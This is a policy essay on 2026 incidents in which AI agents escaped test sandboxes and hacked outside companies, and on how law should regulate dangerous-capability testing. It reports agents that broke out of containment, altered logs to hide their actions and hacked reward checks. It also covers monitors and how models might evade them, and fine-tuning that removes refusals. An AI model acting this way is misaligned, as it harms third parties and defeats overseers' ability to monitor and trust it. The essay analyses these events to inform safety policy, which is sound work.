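Yann LeCun blamed the rogue-AI incidents on people building leaky sandboxes. That explanation fits Anthropic's and Meta's cases well, since somebody left a connection open and the models used it. Anthropic agrees that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on that single layer of defence. It had spent the spring tightening its own security but had overlooked tests, especially those in other companies' environments.

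The explanation fits OpenAI's case less well. Its engineers had tested their sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. The engineers repaired the system in early July, but the agents got out again within days. A better sandbox would have helped, but trying to build one properly is a weak safeguard when the model is better than the builders at finding flaws. The explanation doesn't fit AISI's case at all, because AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access.

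Missing safeguards are a better common factor. After the intrusion, OpenAI built a test of how likely a model is to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Adding the standing instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT normally runs with could make a compromise more than 100 times less likely. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's reasoning as it works, but they weren't running during the tests that led to the intrusion. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

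Anthropic similarly found that the cyber filters on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents the company has studied closely.

The developers made these calculations themselves, after they knew what to look for. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Apart from that exception, the calculations all support the same conclusion, and they help explain why released models behaved so much like prototypes once their safeguards were off.

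AISI's incident occurred during tests in late July, when people outside the developers already had access to both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is less clear whether the models in Anthropic's own cases had been released. Anthropic says it regularly runs the tests involved before release, so Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may not have been available to anyone else when they broke into other companies.

Release doesn't guarantee safeguards either. Anthropic gives selected partners access to Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards for defensive work. A research prototype with several working safeguards could easily be less dangerous to outsiders than a released model used by a partner whose sandbox is badly configured.

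### How serious and how common

Companies that had no part in any experiment lost private data, at least one had records deleted, and Hugging Face's staff spent days repairing the damage. A person who did the same things deliberately might have been prosecuted.

The harm was also far from catastrophic. There are no reports of injuries, or of hospitals or power supplies failing. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought the Hugging Face incident was far from the worst behaviour that safety researchers worry about. In every case, the agents were pursuing their assigned exercise, even if recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had wider goals of its own or had tried to hide what it was doing. The evidence about concealment is less reassuring for OpenAI's agents, since METR found that they had researched how to alter the records of their own actions and had done so on a small scale.

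Although the harm was small, the incident was still an accident, and it offers some evidence of how a larger one might happen. OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot", which seems fair as long as nobody equates the harm it caused with that of a disaster.

We cannot tell from the failure rates in these cases how often an unreleased model will harm someone. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122, or about one in 12. For Mythos 5 alone, it found them in nine of 43, or about one in five.

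Anthropic's denominator includes an enormous number of runs in which the model did not have a working connection, a hopeless task and a plausible real target together. When its researchers built an artificial version of the Mythos 5 scenario, with a misconfigured exercise and no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and newer models about 30%. Applying those figures to ordinary office work would be as misleading as applying the overall rate to scenarios like this one.

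The runs also influenced one another. In AISI's tests, later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left online. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents read the same messages, so the 700 that attacked Hugging Face did not each decide to do so independently. OpenAI had also given them an unusually frustrating test, in which its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

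Counting actions instead of runs doesn't help. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days and warns against treating that number as proof of a rogue AI. A program can try thousands of things in an afternoon, and most of them may fail.

Not every case of internal misbehaviour should count as harm to outsiders. The Decoder describes a May 2026 METR report that used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some involved escaping a sandbox or covering up what had happened. These incidents are good evidence that internal agents can be unreliable, but they don't by themselves establish that anyone outside the companies was harmed.

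The known cases could be an undercount, since developers that haven't searched their records may have missed incidents. These cases were discovered because Hugging Face had good detection, OpenAI traced the attack to itself, and Anthropic then looked for incidents of its own. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for seven months. METR initially checked its own tests and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, which at least shows that such incidents aren't inevitable.

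### From the incidents to a legal duty

A rule that applied only from release would not have covered OpenAI's prototype or Anthropic's, because neither company planned to release its prototype. That is a serious weakness. Even people who don't believe in superintelligence can think that a company should take precautions before running a program that might break into other people's computers.

A rule requiring reports on internally deployed models might not have covered the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face either. Linch, in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, calls greater transparency about internal deployment the obvious inference from the incident. But the models were taking a test, and under Kwon and Casper's definition a model is internally deployed only when it is doing useful work for the company. A duty triggered by a dangerous test result would have come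 too late, because the models did the damage while OpenAI was still testing what they could do.

The incidents support a duty that starts when a capable model can first run code or reach other systems, whatever the developer calls that stage and whether or not it plans a release. They don't support licensing every training run, because no part of them happened during pre-training, when a model has no tools. The earliest trouble began in reinforcement learning, after OpenAI had given its models computers to work on. The argument for a duty that starts earlier still has to rest on the risk of theft.

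Supporters of a research exemption could answer that companies already have good reasons to prevent a repeat. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and now requires monitoring on tests like these. But it already had an obvious interest in containing its agents before July, and it still ran these tests without turning on monitors that it now says would have caught them. Embarrassment is a strong motive for a company that has just been in the news, but it may be weaker for a competitor that hasn't had an incident or hasn't discovered one.

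What the duty requires matters as much as when it begins. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet in May and traced an alarm to the hacking test in June, but the run continued. Having someone watch the agents as they worked, with clear instructions about when to stop them, would have been more useful than a document written before training and then filed away, which wouldn't have stopped the run.

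The duty would also have to cover more than developers. AISI ran its own tests, and Irregular built the environments that Anthropic's and Meta's models escaped. It would be sensible to place the duty on whoever runs a capable agent with reduced safeguards, and to require the developer to check that this operator can contain the agent before giving them access.

The right to sue would have been little help to the victims, since Hugging Face couldn't tell who had attacked it until OpenAI got in touch, and the first two companies Anthropic reached didn't know anything had happened.

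## Whether dangerous-capability testing needs stricter rules or an exemption

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking OpenAI's test of their hacking ability. Such tests are the usual example in arguments about research exemptions because they are safety work that often starts by making a model less safe. Developers may run fewer of these tests if a law treats them like any other AI development, but exempting them would leave out some of the most hazardous models a company handles.

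### What questions alone can miss

The simplest test is to ask a finished model questions and mark its answers. In 2025, OpenAI tested a model called gpt-oss this way, using long-form questions about biological threats. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. Human experts score about 20% on the same questions. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the model beat the experts after further training that removed its refusals and taught it more biology.

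A tester who can only send questions and read the replies has "black-box" access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this isn't enough. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they have to guess which ones matter. They can prove that a problem exists by finding one bad answer, but they can't rule out problems they haven't found. Black-box testing is also unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave only when a particular phrase or pattern appears.

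A tester who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input will make a bad answer more likely, instead of searching by trial and error. They can also retrain the model. Training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of a large language model's safety training, so retraining is a good way to find out what the model can do without that training.

The weights also let a tester inspect the model's internal signals. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users by echoing their politics. A black-box tester can only look for flattery in sample conversations, while a tester with the weights can check whether those signals distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, this kind of flattery is unlikely in any conversation.

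Testers can also use training data to see what the developer taught the model, which helps them decide which subjects to probe. They can check whether the test leaked, too. If the questions and answers were on a website that the developer copied into the training data, a high score may only measure memory. Casper and colleagues also want testers to see code and internal test results, partly to save time, since finding the right settings for retraining a model can take weeks or months.

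Some people think testers can manage with less access. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more carefully that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it shows how the system behaves and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. How much access a tester needs depends on the question. Checking whether a hiring tool treats applicants unfairly mostly requires its outputs. Finding out what a thief could do with stolen weights requires access to the weights, because the tester has to try roughly what the thief would.

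Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that developers often still limited outside testers to black-box access and gave them days instead of weeks. Testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week, whereas the EU's code of practice calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The researchers propose three levels of access, with the deepest for models far more capable than their predecessors.

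The term "black-box" can make access sound safer than it is. Charnock and colleagues count querying a helpful-only model, or one with its filters switched off, as black-box access. So a tester with only black-box access can still use a very dangerous model.

Some developers now give outside evaluators more access than before. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR could use the strongest internal models at four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and read those models' unedited reasoning.

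### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of gpt-oss and would not be able to recall the model afterward. Other developers had estimated the harm from such releases by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues thought this missed an obvious danger, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing. So before the release, they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

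The researchers began with a version that almost never refused requests, and found that it kept its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to make a biology version and a cybersecurity version. The biology version practised biology tasks and learned to use a web browser better, while the cybersecurity version practised hacking challenges. They compared these with OpenAI's o3 and three Chinese models with public weights, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

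The biology version improved a lot, partly because it had stopped refusing. On OpenAI's own tests, it still did worse than o3 on all but one, where it led by one point, and it couldn't match experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the models with public weights, usually by a small margin.

The cybersecurity version barely improved on the original gpt-oss. Neither it nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original had never refused in these tests, so removing its refusals didn't help. Less than a year later, newer OpenAI models broke into a real company, so a reassuring result like this can soon become outdated.

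As a precaution before training gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology-related material in the training data. Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biology scores. More thorough filtering might work better, but OpenAI could only learn how little this filter had done by testing the trained model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field. According to Wallace and colleagues, the results contributed to the decision to release. OpenAI published the weights of the ordinary model but did not release the maliciously trained versions.

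This is good evidence about gpt-oss, though an attacker with better data or tools might have got further. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, which errs on the side of caution. They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one release looking like a big step.

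METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent ones. However, OpenAI had limited the review to improvements it could make within 14 business days, and hadn't asked METR whether to release the model. OpenAI also told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology but didn't say what they were, so METR couldn't check the verdict against them.

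The most dangerous versions of gpt-oss in this study were made for research, and OpenAI never released them. A law that applied only to released models would have covered gpt-oss but not the biology version made from it. Theft of that version would have mattered most before gpt-oss was released, since afterwards anyone with enough money and skill could try to make their own.

### A drug company's experiment

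A research model can be dangerous without being expensive. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a model to propose molecules that might make good drugs, with a scoring system that penalised toxicity. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, its researchers reversed the penalty so that the scoring favoured toxic molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in under six hours the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including some known chemical warfare agents.

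The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. A predicted molecule isn't a weapon, and some of the predictions may well have been wrong. But whatever danger there was came from a list on a company's computer and depended on who could read that list. It would have been the same whether or not the company ever released the model.

Most of the triggers a law might use would not have applied to this project, because the model and the company were both small and a rule about biological data might not extend to chemistry. A trigger based on a capability test would have applied, but only after the experiment had been run, because the experiment was itself the test.

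Urbina and colleagues say they had barely thought about misuse before the conference invited them to speak. If they had needed a licence, they might have chosen another subject, and other drug designers would have missed the warning. A one-page assessment and a secure computer would have added little work or expense.

### The testing dilemma

Strict duties could fall most heavily on the developers that test most thoroughly for danger. OpenAI could have tested gpt-oss only in the form it meant to publish, which scored zero on the biology questions. It would then have had no hazardous version to store or account for. If the law makes the more informative test more burdensome, some developers will choose the less informative one.

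The research organisation FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report tests of their models both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm a model could do if they failed, and tests with them show whether they work. FAR.AI's researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough to get answers, then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the harmless versions, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. The two models would have looked equally worrying if the researchers had tested only knowledge, and testing only refusals wouldn't have shown how much o1 could do for someone who got past its safeguards.

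People who defend computer networks sometimes need models with fewer safeguards too. When Hugging Face's security team tried to use Claude to analyse the attack on its systems, Anthropic's filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the team instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on its own hardware. A law that made such models hard to obtain would have slowed the investigation.

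On the other side, the versions that developers test without safeguards can do the most damage if they get out. Anthropic says it removes the safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do, and acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained. Under a full exemption, nobody outside the company would be entitled to ask whether the test was properly contained.

Only some safety duties would interfere with dangerous-capability testing. A duty to make the model refuse dangerous requests would ruin the test, and a duty to get permission first would delay it. But a developer can check that the network is closed and have a monitor watch the agents without changing what the test measures.

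Containment has some drawbacks. Anthropic points out that internet access can make a test more realistic, and OpenAI expects the tighter security of its testing environment to slow its research. But these drawbacks give a developer little reason to avoid finding out what its model can do.

### The exclusion in the July 2026 bill

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. It would also require them to report certain incidents within 15 days to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who could order a shutdown.

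The list of incidents includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and loss of control. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. All of these count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

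There is a sensible reason to exclude dangerous-capability tests from incident reporting. A tester may repeatedly try to make a model resist shutdown inside a sealed sandbox. If every success were a reportable incident, the department would receive many reports about events that endangered nobody.

The wording is broader than that reason requires. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were still working on a structured set of hacking tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the bill's emergency powers. That seems the more natural reading, although a court might disagree. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer being red-teamed once they had escaped.

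Without the exclusion, OpenAI might well have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The attack killed nobody, and there is no sign that it cost anything near $100 million. But the categories for concealment and loss of control don't require a minimum amount of damage, and METR found that the agents had altered some records of their own actions.

The bill has another gap for unreleased models. It covers companies that make the relevant technology available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI never offered its research prototype to anyone, so on a strict reading the bill would not cover the prototype, even when nobody was testing it. The Secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could perhaps close this gap by rule.

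This may not have been deliberate. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. By 6 August, though, Rep. Ted Lieu was citing "unauthorized hacks of other companies" as a reason to pass the bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed by then all happened during tests, which the bill excludes. Congress could fix this by keeping the exclusion for whatever stays inside the test environment and ending it as soon as a model affects a person or computer outside.

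### Exemption, ordinary duties or a protected route

A full exemption works best for tests that have little chance of affecting anyone else, such as putting virology questions to a helpful-only model on an isolated machine. It would spare small teams like Urbina's any paperwork. But it would have exempted the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it would give companies a reason to label other work as testing. For example, a company whose engineers use a helpful-only model in ordinary research could describe months of that use as a test.

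Applying ordinary duties would avoid arguments about what counts as a test, but testers need to remove many ordinary safeguards, such as refusal training and filters. An approval process could also use up the time available for testing. A two-week approval would take up half of a testing window of 20 working days, and would have lasted longer than the week outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

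The better approach is to protect dangerous-capability testing that meets certain conditions. A developer could remove safeguards for a test without breaking the rules, and a dangerous result wouldn't count as a violation. In return, the developer would have to contain the test, name someone responsible for it and report anything that went wrong.

To contain a test, the developer would check every path to the internet before starting and have a monitor watch the agents as they worked. Anthropic lists both among the measures that could have prevented its own incidents or made them less likely. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that the company has since added real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. After the test, the developer would delete the altered model or store it securely. OpenAI encrypted its research prototype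 after the July intrusion, and it could routinely do the same with every dangerous test version.

The responsible person would need the authority to stop the run. When OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm in June, the staff on call let the test continue. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* proposes a principle: "Whoever removes known safety measures owns what happens next." In practice, whoever approves switching off the safeguards should also have to confirm that the sandbox is ready.

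Developers would report any escape from the test environment, including one that did no harm. They would be more willing to report if doing so promptly protected them from some penalties. Similarly, pilots in the United States can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator for an unintentional violation if they quickly report it to a system run by NASA. The protection shouldn't stop an injured company from suing, because the company would then have to bear losses caused by the developer's test.

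A protected route needs a definition of "test", which companies will try to stretch. The law could require each test to have a written question, an end date and a promise not to use the altered model for other work. That would exclude a helpful-only model that engineers use every day, although some companies would probably still manage to label other work as testing. The conditions should also depend on the danger. A team like Urbina's might need only a short form and a secure computer, while a company testing hundreds of hacking agents would need people to monitor them.

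An exemption would make dangerous-capability testing easier but would not require it. A separate duty to test would still be needed for developers that prefer not to know what their models can do.

### Outside testers and vendors

Outside testers can hold material that attackers want to steal. METR (2026) sorts its data into four classes by sensitivity, and the second most sensitive includes access keys for models without their usual safeguards. In May 2026, attackers were probing METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. During that time, METR accidentally left some sensitive model outputs in a database that a bug exposed. An independent researcher found the bug, and METR believes the attackers did not.

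A law requiring every tester to match OpenAI's security would leave very few testers. It would be more practical for the developer to keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through a controlled connection. Casper and colleagues describe a version in which testers write their tests using a mock model and mock data, then submit them to run on the real ones. Testers could also work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

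A controlled connection isn't perfectly secure. Charnock and colleagues note that a tester who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out parts of its design. But developers already give their employees far more access, and Casper and colleagues suspect that employees are the greater risk to trade secrets, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

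Vendors that build test environments also need clear duties. In the tests where Claude broke into other companies, neither Anthropic nor its vendor, Irregular, knew that the machines could reach the internet. Their contract could have named the person who had to check. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, which would be a good default for the law. The developer would be liable to any outsider its model harmed, and could then try to recover the damages from the vendor.

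Outside testers also depend on the companies they examine. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses the risks of having companies pay their own auditors. Even an unpaid tester may not be able to speak freely. METR reviewed the gpt-oss study under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions didn't change.

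A tester who sees an agent leave its sandbox should be free to tell the regulator without asking the developer first, even though the developer may have good reasons to keep a draft confidential.

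## What early risk assessment can detect and what it costs

A duty to test is worth having only if the tests find problems early enough for someone to act on them. A developer can forecast an unreleased model's abilities before training, check its behaviour during training, and test it before staff start using it for their work.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues proposed that developers look for early warnings in smaller models before a large training run, then repeat the tests at intervals during the run. If the results were worrying, the developer could pause the run or change its training method.

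The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) recommends a thorough risk assessment before a company develops a model and monitoring throughout development, because a dangerous model can cause harm if someone leaks or steals it. It also suggests assessing the model again after a substantial change, such as giving it tools. The government doubted that tests could reliably detect every risk, so it suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and any odd behaviour their staff noticed. All of these measures were voluntary and intended for a few leading companies.

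There is now some evidence about how well assessment works at each point.

### Forecasts before training

Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, included a safety margin called a scaling buffer, which let the company keep training a model for a while without testing it constantly. A model was supposed to pass its danger tests only if a model trained with six times as much effective computing power would still be below the dangerous level.

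In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions across the margin, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought this posed little risk at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but it said numerical predictions might become necessary later.

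This was one company's admission about one area, and it is two years old. But a regulator deciding whether to permit a training run would need this kind of prediction, and the company couldn't make it with confidence even though it knew more about its models than anyone else.

Anthropic disclosed some smaller lapses at the same time. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some tests it hadn't used basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six so that staff wouldn't have to rush. That probably improved the tests, but a longer interval also requires a bigger safety margin, which Anthropic didn't know how to measure.

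A rough forecast is good enough for some decisions. A developer can know that its next model's weights will be worth stealing without knowing how well the model will score on a hacking test. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training in the autumn of 2026, which was mainly for security and alignment work, didn't depend on a precise prediction. A decision to forbid a training run needs a more accurate forecast, because an error of the same size could stop a harmless project.

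The UK government suggested dealing with uncertainty by setting cautious thresholds, so that developers start taking precautions well before a model becomes dangerous. These thresholds also cause more false alarms, which are much more disruptive when the precaution is a halt to training than when it is tighter security.

### Checks during training

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI used AI monitors to review the training of the models involved, including the written reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past attempts at tasks. In a training run that contributed to the research prototype behind most of the attack, it found that the model had increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and probed the limits of its tools.

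One task asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored. It then copied the answer and earned a high score. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. OpenAI reports that the agent discovered its browser had administrator privileges and used them to take control of the machine and change the time.

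These tricks earned high scores, so the model learned through reinforcement learning that breaking out of bounds works. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks, but says it can't be sure every task can be solved as intended because its training runs are so large.

The monitors also looked for agents communicating without permission. During one run, the more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply while the overall rate stayed roughly level, so a developer that only counted messages would have missed the increase.

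This is good evidence that warning signs existed during training. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI would have spotted them, since its researchers had improved the monitors using what they learned from the attack. A rising graph also doesn't prove that the training caused the attack, and OpenAI says only that rewarding this behaviour may have contributed.

Anthropic came closer to testing the cause by deliberately training a model on 80 real training environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. Its researchers then put the model through simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another AI simulating the outside world. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies, and it would give advice on building biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations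 on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

An ordinary training run contains a much smaller proportion of bad environments than this one did, so we can't use this result to estimate the size of the effect in ordinary training. The experiment does make it more plausible that a developer can prevent some dangerous behaviour by fixing faulty tasks before the model learns from them.

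In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a saved copy from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments. A test just before release might have found the same habits, but by then the company would have had far more training to undo.

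By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and in April it stopped all changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

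OpenAI had a similar problem in June, when the right people received an alarm but let the test continue. OpenAI estimates that its improved monitors would have given more than a day's warning of the Hugging Face break-in, but the warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it. To make such a response more likely, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

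If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a monitor flags its behaviour, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to behave. Monitoring a finished model doesn't carry this risk. Anthropic modified its new training monitor to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. The company also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide its thinking, but it found that it had accidentally trained on such reasoning in a fraction of runs.

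Models' written reasoning is currently very revealing. According to OpenAI, its models sometimes tried to conceal their cheating from automated graders and discussed those attempts openly in their reasoning. Lawmakers would need to revisit any law that relied on monitoring this reasoning if it became less revealing.

### Tests before internal use and the August 2026 Risk Report

By the time staff are ready to use a model, the developer can test it instead of guessing what it can do. Assessments should be most reliable at this point, but the best models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure.

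Anthropic's policy used to rely heavily on thresholds. If a model crossed one, for example by being able to automate a junior AI researcher's work, the company had to strengthen its safeguards. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the relevant research threshold. But Anthropic said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it wouldn't have to rely on those judgements alone.

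Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the policy and introduced regular Risk Reports, starting with its *Risk Report* (2026) for February. The second, published on 14 August, runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. It includes the unreleased Model 2. Axios reports that staff were already using the model for coding, agentic work and generating data, so the review was not a test the model had to pass before internal use.

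*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the August document claim by claim. On misalignment, it starts with individual computations inside a model. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. This definition includes a hidden scheme behind an answer that looks fine, but excludes honest mistakes.

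The risk is the total catastrophic harm that Anthropic expects from such computations despite its safeguards. Anthropic divides this harm into harm from misalignment it already knows about, from unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and from unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. The risk from each kind of misalignment is the chance that it occurs, multiplied by the harm it would then do, multiplied by the fraction of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop.

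Anthropic doesn't have good enough numbers to calculate the risk, so it argues for each part of its assessment in words. It considers eight ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, including sabotaging safety research, poisoning the data that will train future models, and copying itself out of the company. It argues that its models probably can't do much of this secretly, because they are bad at carrying out complicated plans without revealing them in their written reasoning. Anthropic thinks it would probably have noticed misalignment that showed up everywhere, but it is less sure about misalignment confined to rare circumstances, which its tests might never reproduce.

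On this reasoning, Anthropic would have rated the risk as very low, but it settled on "low" because it had become less certain. A later Anthropic system card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, attributes the change to the recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating had been "very low" in February. In April, for Mythos Preview, Anthropic put it at very low but higher than for earlier models. It had seen a willingness to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, but didn't believe that this significantly raised the risk of seriously harmful actions.

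So the higher rating mostly reflects a loss of confidence in the earlier assessments. That is a sensible response to surprising news, but it also means the February assessment was too confident. At least one of Anthropic's own break-ins had already happened by then, and the company hadn't noticed.

Mowshowitz stresses that Anthropic found the break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, even though part of Anthropic's argument is that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. Mowshowitz also thinks that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which would make the test results least reliable for the most dangerous models. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models were better at acting secretly than it believes, many of its other claims would fail too.

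The evidence on Model 2's capabilities is also thin. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements. When one model already solves nearly every task in a test, a better model can't score much higher. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a commentary, explains that this lower confidence concerns the risk that AI will automate research and development, which stayed at "low". It wasn't the reason for the change in the misalignment rating. METR had already concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D.

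The remaining measures give different estimates of how big an advance Model 2 was. Mowshowitz reports that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, which would be about a month's progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5, so small differences on this test may not mean much. Anthropic described Model 2 as a noticeable improvement, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

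An assessment like this can be useful even though it can't certify that an internal model is safe. Mowshowitz was initially sceptical of the Risk Reports but came to value them because Anthropic disclosed alarming things it wasn't obliged to disclose. Writing down a long argument also makes it possible to find the weakest step, and Anthropic identified some of the weak steps itself.

Another limitation of a voluntary policy is that the company can change it. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, saying the new wording better matched the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the new version is too narrow, and expects any frontier company to alter a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A threshold set in advance is meant to bind the company even when it would rather not be bound. A company should be able to correct a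 badly written threshold, but it is a poor judge of whether the threshold is badly written when a valuable model is about to cross it.

### What the precautions cost

Judging by what OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, the computing power and delay involved in early duties are a larger burden than the paperwork that critics usually object to.

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 26 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning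 run was still on hold while staff ran smaller ones to test the safeguards.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rule covers any use with tools. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks.

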